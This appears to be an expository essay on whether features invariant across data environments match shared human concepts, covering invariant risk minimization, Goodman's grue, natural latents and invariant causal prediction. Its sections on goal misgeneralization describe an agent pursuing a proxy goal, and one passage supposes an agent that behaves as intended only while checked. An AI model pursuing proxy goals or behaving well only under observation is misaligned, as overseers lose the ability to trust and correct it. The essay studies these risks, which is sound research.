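# Whether invariance across environments picks out the concepts humans share

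## The question and the terms it needs

A machine-learning system makes predictions from features of its data, such as the shapes and colours in a photograph. A feature is invariant if its relation to what the system predicts stays the same when the data comes from a different source, such as another country, hospital or camera. Statisticians and computer scientists look for invariant features to build systems that keep working in unfamiliar conditions. Some also believe that a feature that is invariant across every source is a real property of the thing in the picture, the one a person would point to, and that any other feature is an accident of how someone collected the data. If they are right, invariance would also help with a problem in AI safety, which is that a system that has learned an accident of its training data may pursue it as a goal.

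In the standard example, from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) imagined a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so the network can reach a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a beach. A few of the training photographs will show cows on sand, but Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later pointed out in *Against All Likelihood* (2026) that a network can still reach zero training error by applying the colour rule to the majority and memorizing the exceptions. Zero training error therefore doesn't show that the network has learned to recognize the animals themselves.

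The cow example, though not the camel one, comes from real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran pictures of cows through a commercial image tagger. The tagger labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. They then measured error rates on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals' movement, at 20 places in the American Southwest. A classifier got 19% of images wrong at places where it had trained and 41% wrong at new places in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, so error still more than doubled at new places. The crops keep a little of the background, but new places also differ in lighting and camera type, so background features such as grass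 are only part of the problem.

Increasing model size has not solved this problem. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that match images with text. One test used composite pictures of city cars and country cars, each pasted onto an urban or a rural background beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, that could also mislead the model. They scored each model on the combination it handled worst. Model size had almost no correlation with that score (0.05), though it had a correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark. The amount of training data correlated more strongly with the worst-combination score, at 0.41. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 79%, while models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54%.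 This kind of filtering selects good pairs of images and captions without comparing sources, so the result shows that the choice of data matters but leaves open whether invariance is the right way to choose it.

### Comparing sources

The remedy that Arjovsky and colleagues propose starts with keeping data from different sources separate, whereas researchers usually shuffle it together without thinking. MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, mixes the work of different writers so that the training and test sets look alike. This destroys the information about which patterns hold for every writer and which hold for only a few. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but it should be distrusted because its strength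 varies.

An environment, or domain, is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs X (here pictures) and labels Y (here 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel). Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training, which pools the data from all environments and chooses the predictor with the lowest average error. A representation Φ is a function that keeps some features of each input and drops others, and a classifier turns what it keeps into a prediction. A representation and a classifier together form an invariant predictor if the same classifier is the best possible one for that representation in every environment.

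For the usual measures of error, the best classifier outputs the average label among inputs that share a summary. The requirement is then that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] be the same in all environments for every summary h they have in common. Lopez-Paz writes the same idea as a statement of independence, in which the environment a picture came from gives no further information about its label once you know Φ(X).

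An example with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in both countries, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. Cows make up 80% of green pictures in the first country and 90% in the second. A Φ that keeps only the colour of the ground therefore fails the test, because no single classifier is best in both countries. A Φ that keeps only the animal's outline passes if 99% of cow-shaped animals are cows in each country. ERM, trained on an equal mixture of the two sets, can use a colour cue that is right 85% of the time, and nothing in its objective penalizes this.

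Invariance alone is easy to achieve. A Φ that discards the whole picture is invariant here, because half of the animals are cows in both countries, but it predicts nothing. The training objective must therefore also require accuracy, and invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, combines the two requirements. Seven years later, Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM's superiority over ERM was limited.

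### Goals that matched only in training

The grass problem has a counterpart in systems that act. In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that chooses actions) learns by trial and error to collect reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, meaning an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. An agent that gets stuck against an obstacle fails because it lacks capability, which is usually less dangerous because the agent accomplishes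 little.

A system can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, as in the coin game, where the reward was always for the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress this point in *Goal Misgeneralization* and extend the definition to any learning system. They count a system's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the system has an inner representation of the goal or a desire for it. They also require that the system can do the intended task in the new setting, or could be quickly tuned to do it. Otherwise the failure is one of capability.

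The agent's failure closely resembles the cow classifier's, as Langosco and colleagues remark, because in both cases two things coincided in training and the system relied on the wrong one. They also note that it is hard to tell whether a classifier lacks a skill or has the wrong aim, whereas an agent can be clearly skilled at moving around its world even while it heads for the wrong place. The question matters in practice for current AI systems because developers train them in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the values the system acts on, as Brown and Young (2026) observe in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*.

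### What "spurious" can mean

People call the link between cows and grass spurious for different reasons. Arjovsky and colleagues mean that we should not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. A statistician means that it is not causal. Many people who hear the example object that nobody would call an animal a cow because it stands on grass. So "not spurious" can describe a feature that is stable across sources, one that is causal, or one that people use. Grass seems to lack all three properties, which makes the example persuasive but also means it cannot show whether the properties go together.

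Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, published in *Big Data & Society*, give an example of a correlation that is spurious by the statistician's definition but acceptable by the standard of stability. The phase of the moon drives both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night. Tidal range therefore helps predict night brightness, and it does so dependably because the moon's cycle is regular. But tidal range does not cause the brightness, so changing the tide would not make the night lighter or darker.

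Bell and Wang wanted to know which meaning researchers have in mind. They searched Semantic Scholar, an index of scientific papers, for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and retrieved 713 papers. They kept the 49 relevant papers from a random sample of 200 and added 16 that recurred in the bibliographies. Each of them read the 65 papers separately and noted why each paper treated a correlation as bad. They then compared notes until they agreed on a set of reasons, which they call frames. They and an assistant applied the frames to the remaining 513 papers, of which 222 were relevant. This brought the total to 287 papers, each of which could count under several frames.

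| Frame | What a model should use | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 | 44% |
| Relevance | correlations relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| Harmfulness | correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| Human-likeness | correlations a person would use for the same task | 53 | 18% |
| Causal definition | correlations that are causal | 12 | 4% |

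The statistical definition has nearly dropped out of use in this literature, and appeals to generalization (44%) outnumber appeals to human judgment (18%). These counts reflect how researchers justify their work in print. They depend on the coders' judgment and would miss a paper on causal inference that uses none of the three search phrases. Still, the gap matters for reading the technical work, because success by the most common standard shows that a method's features hold up on new data, but not that people use those features.

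In easy cases the frames agree. Bell and Wang describe a network meant to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals that instead learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token is irrelevant to the disease, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a misdiagnosis could hurt someone. But harder cases are not rare. Online abuse falls disproportionately on minority groups, so the correlation between mentions of those groups and abusive text is stable, and a filter that relies on it will flag innocent posts. Image classifiers often use an animal's texture where people use its shape. A cow's hide may be as stable a sign of a cow as its outline, and it depends just as much on the animal's biology, so a classifier that used only hide could be stable and causal and still classify animals in a way that no person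 does.

Bell and Wang also found that researchers who appeal to generalization rarely say which new data they have in mind. This matters because one can describe conditions under which any given correlation breaks, so requiring stability under all conditions would rule out every correlation. The human standard is also incomplete, because it assumes that people agree. Here, a shared concept is a way of sorting cases that different people agree on, as measured by the labels they give and by which things they judge similar. We can therefore find out whether a given concept is shared by asking people.

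### Four steps from invariance to goals

Anyone who hopes that invariance will make a system pursue what people meant is relying on four claims in a row:

1. A feature that is invariant in the training environments is invariant in all the environments that matter.
2. A feature that is invariant in all of them is causal.
3. A causal feature is one that people share.
4. A system that has learned the shared feature pursues the goal that people attach to it.

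Each can fail while the others hold, and evidence for one is often presented as if it were evidence for the whole chain.

A feature that is invariant across the training environments may not be invariant across all environments. If farmers in both countries fit their cows with yellow ear tags, a tag detector looks invariant across the two but fails in a third country where nobody uses tags. More environments help only if they differ in the right respects. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of one dataset give no useful contrast, because they follow the same distribution, and that splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable can destroy the invariance one is looking for.

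The link between invariance and causes depends on what counts as an environment. Arjovsky and colleagues include every intervention that leaves intact the way the label depends on its direct causes (with a limit on how noisy the label may become). Across a set that large, an invariant predictor has to rely on those direct causes alone. Real collections of data are much smaller. If the environments are the tide records of one harbour in twenty different years, tidal range passes as an invariant predictor of bright nights, but it fails once the set includes a year in which a barrier halved the tides. Applying the idea to photographs is also odd, because pixels do not cause one another. Arjovsky and colleagues reply that the causal relations hold between the things in front of the camera, and that stable patterns in the image are a proxy for them.

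The founding paper mostly asserts the step from causal features to shared ones, claiming that "all cows exhibit features that allow us to recognize them as so", whatever the context. This is plausible for cows, but an algorithm may not settle on the same features that people do, since several may be equally stable and equally causal. For example, an animal's DNA explains why it is a cow better than its outline does, but people don't use DNA to recognize a cow across a field.

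The last claim concerns what a system does with a feature once it has it. The coin game shows why invariance looked promising here. If the coin's position varies across environments and reward is the label, the relation between reward and touching the coin stays fixed, while the relation between reward and reaching the right-hand end varies. But someone has to think of moving the coin. If nobody does, an agent can understand the world very well and still learn the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. It starts from an earlier theorem that an agent which acts optimally under every change to its environment must have learned the environment's true causal structure. That theorem takes the agent's goal as given. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same ways of acting are best for both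 under all the training conditions. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method might return any agent that is fully capable in training, and the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, then the method may return an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Actual training methods favour some agents over others, and the theorem does not establish which ones. It does mean that an agent can represent the coin and the wall accurately, as two different things, and still run to the wall.

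## Philosophical arguments that what is real is what stays invariant

Physicists have long tied reality to invariance, and philosophers have built general theories on this practice. Lopez-Paz relies most on the theory in *Invariances* (2001), by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick held that an objective fact is one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. A transformation is a change in the conditions under which people observe or describe something, such as a change of observer, place or measuring procedure. A transformation is admissible if a real feature of the thing has to survive it.

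Special relativity provides the standard example. If a rod one metre long flies past you at 60% of the speed of light, you will measure it as 0.8 metres long. Someone travelling with it will measure one metre, and neither of you has made a mistake. Length therefore depends on the observer. The space-time interval between two events does not. It combines the time between them, dt, with the distances between them in the three directions of space:

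ds² = c²dt² − dx² − dy² − dz²

Here c is the speed of light. Suppose a clock travelling with the rod ticks twice. For someone travelling with the clock, the ticks are four seconds apart and happen in the same place. If distance is measured in light-seconds (the distance light covers in a second), that person gets ds² = 4² − 0² = 16. You measure five seconds between the ticks and find that the clock has moved three light-seconds, so you get ds² = 5² − 3², which is also 16.

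Nozick thought that invariance explains what people ordinarily mean by objectivity. People can reach an objective fact from different angles, they can agree about it, and it holds whatever they believe or hope. But he claimed only that people can agree on such facts, not that they build their concepts around them. The example from relativity suggests that they often don't. Nearly everyone has the concept of length, which isn't invariant but works well in daily life because it barely changes at everyday speeds. Few people have the concept of a space-time interval, even though it is invariant. If that is typical, people form concepts of what is stable under familiar conditions, and a method that demanded stability under all conditions would sometimes discard those concepts.

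The argument from physics also supports invariance as a necessary condition for being real, but not as a sufficient one. In Newtonian mechanics, adding the same velocity to every object in the universe leaves all accelerations unchanged, so no mechanical experiment can detect absolute velocity. Many philosophers of physics conclude that absolute velocity is not real. Lopez-Paz quotes the principle behind this conclusion from Caspar Jacobs's *Invariance or Equivalence* (2021): if a symmetry of our theories changes a quantity, that quantity is not physically real. A principle of this form would justify rejecting the link between cows and grass because it varies, but it would not show that whatever remains is real.

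### Causes, and truths that work

James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), requires less than Nozick does. He holds that a generalization describes a causal relationship if and only if it is invariant under some appropriate set of interventions. An intervention on X with respect to Y changes X in such a way that any change in Y happens only because X changed. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, until a very heavy weight deforms it. Woodward's account still counts the relation between weight and stretch as causal, because you can control the stretch by changing the weight within some range. The relation between tides and bright nights is not causal, because you cannot use either one to control the other.

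Woodward adds that a claim of invariance is incomplete until it specifies the changes under which the relation holds. Invariance is therefore a matter of degree, and a relation can be causal because it holds under some interventions, yet fail under the conditions a system encounters next. Someone who wants a classifier to work in a third country needs to know that the relation it relies on also holds there.

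Nozick also argues on practical grounds that true beliefs are useful for a very wide range of purposes, while a false belief may succeed in some situations and fail in others. But he warns that a long run of success is weak evidence that a theory is true. Newton's theory is false, yet it predicts well wherever its predictions are close to those of relativity, and our present theories may succeed for the same reason. Similarly, in goal misgeneralization, an agent that aims for the wall collects every reward as long as the coin is next to the wall.

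Lopez-Paz uses these ideas to criticize maximum likelihood, the usual training principle for language models, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text in its training data. If that text repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, the model would answer Berlin, and that answer would be right by the standard of likelihood. A person would look for agreement among newspapers, teachers, encyclopedias and friends, and would discount one large source that all the others contradicted. Lopez-Paz proposes something similar for language models, posing a question in several contexts and keeping what the answers have in common. Comparing sources this way works only if they are independent. Ten newspapers that copy one news agency will agree whether or not the agency is right.

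He then maps Nozick's account of how science proceeds onto invariant risk minimization (IRM):

| Nozick's account of science | Counterpart in IRM |
|---|---|
| Phenomena | The inputs and labels from each environment |
| Mathematical representation | The representation Φ |
| Admissible transformations | The environments |
| Basic invariant entities | The classifier |
| Fundamental theory | The representation and classifier together |

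On this mapping, the invariant thing is a classifier, a rule connecting features to labels, and not an object such as a cow. Lopez-Paz welcomes this, siding with structural realism, the view that the lasting discoveries of science are relations between things. For example, Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's theory after physicists gave up the ether that Fresnel had believed in. Lopez-Paz also retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Moritz Schlick, in which a surgeon swaps a person's optic and auditory nerves. The person would hear light and see sound, but could still discover the same laws of nature. This supports the idea that laws are objective. It gives less support to the idea that concepts are shared, because two minds could agree on every law while differing greatly in how things appear to them.

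The mapping is looser in another respect. In Nozick's account, scientists revise the theory, the representation, the transformations and the list of basic entities together. In IRM, somebody supplies the environments beforehand and the algorithm adjusts only the representation and the classifier.

### Who chooses the transformations?

Nozick's definition appears to be circular, because it defines objective facts as those that survive the admissible transformations, and admissible transformations as those that objective facts have to survive. Others who linked objectivity or causation to invariance met the same difficulty. In *Symmetry* (1952), the mathematician Hermann Weyl equated objectivity with invariance under a group of transformations, but conceded that it may not always be clear from nature which group is the right one. In *What Invariance Is and How to Test for It* (2014), Federica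 Russo describes how social scientists divide a population into subpopulations and test whether a causal structure holds across them. She concludes that there is no "golden recipe" for choosing the subpopulations, because defining the right population is a large part of the research.

Nozick answers that facts and transformations develop together, in what he calls a bootstrap process. People start from the phenomena and from the invariances that evolution equipped them to notice. When new facts conflict with the existing picture, scientists change the theory, the transformations or their view of what is basic until everything fits again. For example, lengths and durations were invariant under the transformations of classical mechanics. When observations conflicted with that scheme, physicists adopted relativity's wider set of transformations, under which lengths and durations vary but the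 spacetime interval does not.

In physics this circularity is not vicious, because measurements can force physicists to revise any part of it. Nobody could have kept the old transformations just by declaring them admissible. This answer applies poorly to a training algorithm with a fixed list of environments, because the algorithm has no way to detect that the list is wrong. Whoever wrote the list has therefore decided in advance which environments count.

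Even new data may leave the choice open. Suppose a classifier that recognizes cows by their outlines works in every country until it is tested on pictures from a town where butchers keep life-size model cows outside their shops. One could conclude that outline was never a real feature of cows, or that model cows don't belong in the test. Lopez-Paz mentions a principle of the physicist Pierre Curie that leads to the same choice. If we find an unexpected asymmetry, either our account of the causes has left something out or a transformation we thought admissible is not. Most people would decide whether the model cows belong in the test by using the concept of a cow they already have.

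Bas van Fraassen argued in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that picking out the relevant features of a problem is equivalent to defining the transformations that leave the problem essentially the same. If so, a designer who varies the background and holds the animal fixed has already stated, in another form, that the animal is the relevant feature. An algorithm that then recovers the animal is useful, because collecting pictures from twenty countries is much easier than writing down what a cow looks like, but its success is weak evidence that invariance finds human concepts without human help.

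Lopez-Paz thinks the main objection to his position is that one could avoid the choice by collecting enough data to see every correlation under every condition. He replies that the world keeps producing new conditions, so the data will always miss some.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had already shown, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), that the same data can fit generalisations that disagree about cases outside the data. He defined an artificial colour, grue. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Let t be the start of 2040. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although they predict different colours for an emerald first dug up in 2041.

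Varying the environment doesn't help if all the variation happens before t. Emeralds examined before t are all grue, whether they come from Colombia or Zambia, in daylight or lamplight, and in every laboratory on Earth. The same problem arises with classifying cows. One possible rule labels an animal a cow if it is cow-shaped and the picture comes from a training country, or if it is camel-shaped and the picture comes from anywhere else. A network could follow this rule wherever pictures contain clues to their origin, such as vegetation or road signs. On every training picture, it gives the same answer as the rule that uses only the animal's outline, so it is just as accurate and just as invariant. An objective that depends only on predictions in the training environments cannot separate the two. Adding a country to the training set eliminates the rules that go wrong in that country, but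 leaves those that go wrong only in countries outside the training set.

Goodman argued that grue can't be dismissed as less invariant than green because its definition mentions a date. If bleen is the reverse of grue, a bleen object is blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would object that this definition mentions a date. Requiring real features to stay the same over time doesn't resolve the dispute, because one must first decide whether sameness means staying green or staying grue. Testing for invariance across environments likewise requires deciding what counts as the same feature in a new environment.

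Goodman's own solution was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions and have never used "grue". On that view, people count green as invariant because they share a habit, rather than sharing the concept because it is invariant. A realist can reply that the habit has an explanation, since creatures that expected grue-like changes would have done badly. Nozick's remark about evolution supports this reply. Both sides accept that something besides the data has to favour green. In a neural network, the architecture and training procedure play this role by making some rules easier to learn than others. These biases need not match human ones. A network that sorts cows from camels by the colour of the ground is following a simple rule, but not one that people would choose.

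Goals can also be grue-like. An agent that wants the coin in levels resembling the training levels, and the wall in all others, earns full reward no matter how varied the training levels are. So does an agent whose goal is to behave as intended only while someone is checking. Goodman's argument shows that no finite set of environments can rule out such goals by itself. Neither his argument nor the theorem of Friedl and colleagues shows that such goals are likely.

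### Real kinds and useful categories

Even if someone found the right transformations and a training method that favored sensible solutions, the features that stayed invariant might differ from the ones people use. A natural kind is a category that corresponds to real structure in the world rather than to a human convention, and philosophers disagree about which categories qualify.

Richard Boyd argued in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) that many kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. This account suits biological species. Cows tend to have hooves, hides, a complicated stomach and a familiar outline, but no single property is essential, since a calf born with three legs is still a cow. The properties go together because cows share ancestors, breed with one another and develop in similar ways. These mechanisms operate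 in every country, so an outline that indicates a cow in one country also indicates a cow in another.

Boyd's account gives a reason to expect a pattern to continue, which invariance alone does not. Cows eat grass, so a mechanism keeps the two together and their link is not a mere accident, though this mechanism is looser than the one that connects a cow with its hooves. Boyd also thought that which clusters count as kinds depends partly on what scientists in a field need to infer. His account therefore does not yield a single correct way of sorting, and an ecologist and a geneticist may have good reasons to group the same animals differently.

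Other concepts depend much more directly on human interests. A weed is a plant that grows where somebody doesn't want it, so the same plant can be a weed in one garden and a crop in another. Shells, coins and entries in a bank's records have all been money because people accepted them as payment, though they share no physical property that other things lack. "Jade" covers two minerals of different composition, jadeite and nephrite, which people grouped together because both are tough, attractive and good for carving.

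An invariance-based method can learn the concept "weed", but only with the right inputs. If a classifier's only inputs are pictures of plants, the relation between picture and label changes from garden to garden, and a method that requires invariance will discard whatever the classifier had learned. If the inputs also record what each gardener wants, the relation is the same in every garden. Much of what people want from machines involves concepts like this. Which emails a filter should block depends on the recipient, and a household robot that tidies a room needs information about what the owner counts as tidy. Cows are therefore a favourable example for the view that invariant features are shared ones, because what counts as a cow depends mostly on biology rather than on what people care about.

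### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that real structure and human concepts overlap heavily, and not by coincidence. *Natural Abstraction* (2022), a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes his hypothesis that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. Under this hypothesis, these small summaries are the concepts people typically use, and a wide variety of cognitive systems, including artificial ones, will learn roughly the same summaries.

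A rotating gear illustrates the idea. It contains a vast number of atoms, but predicting the rest of the machine takes little more than the gear's speed of rotation. One can estimate that speed from any small patch of the gear, whereas the jiggling of a single atom leaves no trace in a distant patch. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a detailed exposition and critique by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, explains why Wentworth expects this to be common. Physical influences travel through many intermediate steps, and noise and chaos destroy most information on the way. Only information that many parts of a system carry at once survives. Different minds mostly need to predict things at a distance, so they will rely on the same surviving information. The hypothesis also covers artefacts, so cars could be natural abstractions just as trees are, although philosophers dispute whether artefacts can be natural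 kinds.

Erik and colleagues point out that the hypothesis also requires the available abstractions to be roughly discrete. A mind could track a gear's speed and its temperature, but it could also track a mixture, such as twice the speed plus three times the temperature, and every patch of the gear carries the information for that too. If minds could settle on any of infinitely many mixtures, they would use the same information without having the same concepts. This is similar to Goodman's problem, with mixtures in place of grue. As of 2023, none of the programme's mathematical results ruled out these mixtures.

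### What a natural latent guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a precise result about when one observer's concepts translate into another's. They imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who each explain a pair of observable things, X₁ and X₂, by means of a latent variable Λ, which is a quantity that neither of them observes directly. For example, X₁ and X₂ could be the first 500 and the next 500 rolls of a loaded die, and Λ its bias. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

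- Mediation: given Λ, the two observables are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observable alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The die's bias meets the mediation condition exactly, because the rolls have nothing in common apart from the bias, and the redundancy condition approximately, because 500 rolls give a good estimate of it. The temperature of a gas is another example. You can determine it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions in one portion from those in a distant one.

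The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that both of their latent variables satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof starts from mediation, which means that all the information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through Bob's variable. If Alice's variable is recoverable from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, it is part of that shared information, so Bob's variable determines it. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁. He could equally use X₂. Alice's variable can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

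The result tolerates small errors in the two conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give an example in which someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it 1,000 more times. The second batch usually shows which side was more common in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin flip has an uncertainty of one bit). The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

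The guarantee is only that Bob's variable contains Alice's. His may contain much more, so her concept could be a tiny part of something she would not recognize. If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other, but a natural latent need not exist. In the exact case, one exists only when some quantity can be computed from each observable separately and accounts for all the dependence between them.

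### Agreement is different from stability

The theorem is about two observers who face the same distribution of data, whereas a test of invariance compares several distributions. Observers who share one distribution can agree perfectly on a concept that reflects an accident of that distribution. Let X₁ be the outline of an animal and X₂ the ground beneath it. Suppose that in Alice and Bob's world cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand, and that all other details of animal and ground vary independently. The variable that takes one value for cow-on-grass and another for camel-on-sand is then an exact natural latent, because the outline alone determines it, the ground alone determines it, and it explains the whole connection between them. Alice and Bob can translate this concept without error, but it will stop working for both of them when they meet a cow on a beach, where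 the outline gives one value and the ground gives the other. The coin and the wall in the video game are linked in the same way during training.

If 10% of the animals stand on the wrong ground, and cows and camels are equally common, the ground leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which animal it is, out of a possible one bit. Redundancy then fails badly, and the type of animal is no longer a natural latent of these two observables. The failure depends on how loose the association is, not on whether it varies from one country to another.

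The two ideas can be combined by treating each observable as a whole data set. Let X₁ be the labelled pictures from one country and X₂ those from another. Suppose the same unknown rule connects outline and label in both countries, but each country has its own rate of cows on grass, unrelated to the other's. Either data set is enough to learn the rule, but neither is enough to learn the other country's rate. The rule is then approximately a natural latent and the rates are not, which is the result IRM is designed to produce. But the result still depends on the choice of countries. If farmers in both use yellow ear tags, the link between tags and cows can also be learned from either data set.

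### Objections to natural abstraction

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. Erik and colleagues had already objected that every definition in the programme depends on such a division. They describe two particles that are always either both left or both right of a line. If the system is described by the two positions, either position is enough to tell which side the pair is on, so that information is redundant. The system can be described equally well by the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and physicists use both descriptions. In the second, only the centre of mass shows which side the pair is on, so the information is not redundant. Redundancy therefore depends on the choice of variables, much as invariance depends on the choice of admissible transformations for Nozick, and there is no theory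 yet of which choice is right.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, and near agreement may not be enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), a post from Wentworth's own programme, gives a counterexample in which a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰. Roughly 50 bits of evidence would therefore convert either of them to the other's view, far fewer than the million bits in the message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

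The post also offers a partial fix, a way of constructing the latent variables that keeps them close when the predictions are close, though the guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows. Some readers replied that the example is harmless, because a small amount of evidence sometimes should transform how a person sees a system. They may be right, but it means that two observers need more than broadly similar experience before the theorem applies to them. People's expectations differ from one another's and from those of a machine trained on text or photographs.

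A separate difficulty is that one thing can be a function of another and still be hard to compute from it. Erik and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling procedure that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to reverse, even though the scrambled version contains all the information in the original. An AI system's internal variables might likewise determine a human concept that nobody could practically compute from them.

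The theory also had a gap in its generality. The 2025 theorem requires a latent variable that the observables determine exactly or nearly so, whereas earlier work had allowed variables with irrelevant random noise mixed in. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that whenever a variable of the noisy kind exists, so does one of the cleaner kind. In an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they reported a fatal flaw in that proof. They announced a new proof a year after the original.

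None of these results shows that minds or machines learn natural latents. Erik and colleagues noted in 2023 that no theorem implied any form of the claim that different systems converge on the same abstractions. The 2025 theorem describes what follows if Alice's concept is natural, but not whether she would form such a concept. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that she would have reason to. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between two observables, so a system with limited capacity has a reason to use it. It is also the largest variable that each observable determines on its own, so a system with unreliable inputs has a reason to track it.

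The scope of this argument depends on which connections a system needs to predict. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone nearby but leaves no usable trace in another galaxy. The mathematical results that Erik and colleagues examined mostly concern information that survives over unlimited distances, whereas most human concepts are useful over metres, days or years. A different set of summaries could be just as natural for a system that works at a different scale or needs to predict different things.

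## Theorems under which invariance finds causes

The theorems about natural latents concern observers who share one distribution of data. Another group of theorems starts from several distributions and shows when comparing them reveals what causes what. These results are the best evidence for the claim that a feature invariant across enough environments is a cause.

### Causes as equations

A structural causal model describes a system with one equation for each variable. The equation computes the variable from its direct causes, which statisticians call its parents, and from random noise. On an invented dairy farm, the amount of feed might determine the amount of milk, and the milk might determine the butter:

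feed ← noise

milk ← feed + noise

butter ← milk + noise

Arrows replace the equals signs because each equation works in only one direction. Giving the cows more feed produces more milk and butter, but changing the amount of butter doesn't affect the milk or the feed.

An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its parents, as when the farmer sells all the milk and butter production falls to zero. A soft intervention keeps the link but changes how the variable depends on its parents or how noisy it is, as when a worn churn makes the yield of butter erratic. Each intervention produces a new joint distribution, and so a new environment.

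As long as nobody interferes with the equation for milk, the relation of milk to feed is the same in every environment. The relation of milk to butter varies, because on a farm that sells all its milk, the amount of butter gives no information about the amount of milk. So it follows almost from the definition that a variable's parents predict it invariantly. It is harder to establish when we can infer a variable's parents from an invariant relation.

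### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). The data are measurements of a target Y and of candidate causes X₁ to Xₚ in two or more environments. The procedure assumes that for some set S* of the candidates, one equation holds everywhere:

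Y = μ + Σ γₖXₖ + ε, with the sum running over the variables in S*

The coefficients γₖ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every environment, and ε must be independent of the variables in S*. The parents of Y satisfy these conditions if the relations are linear, no hidden variable influences both Y and its parents, and no environment changes the equation for Y.

The procedure has three steps:

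1. For every possible set S of candidates, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that one linear rule predicts Y from S in all environments, with errors that follow the same distribution. A fast version fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Discard the sets for which the test rejects this hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
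3. Report only the variables that belong to every remaining set.

If the tests for milk leave two sets, {feed, breed} and {feed, rainfall}, the procedure reports feed, because it is in both. If the tests leave {feed} and {rainfall}, the procedure reports nothing, because no variable is in both.

The reported set lies inside S* with probability at least 1 − α. The hypothesis is true for S*, so the test discards S* with probability at most α, and whenever S* remains, every variable common to all the remaining sets belongs to S*. This guarantee does not require knowing which variables changed between environments, or how.

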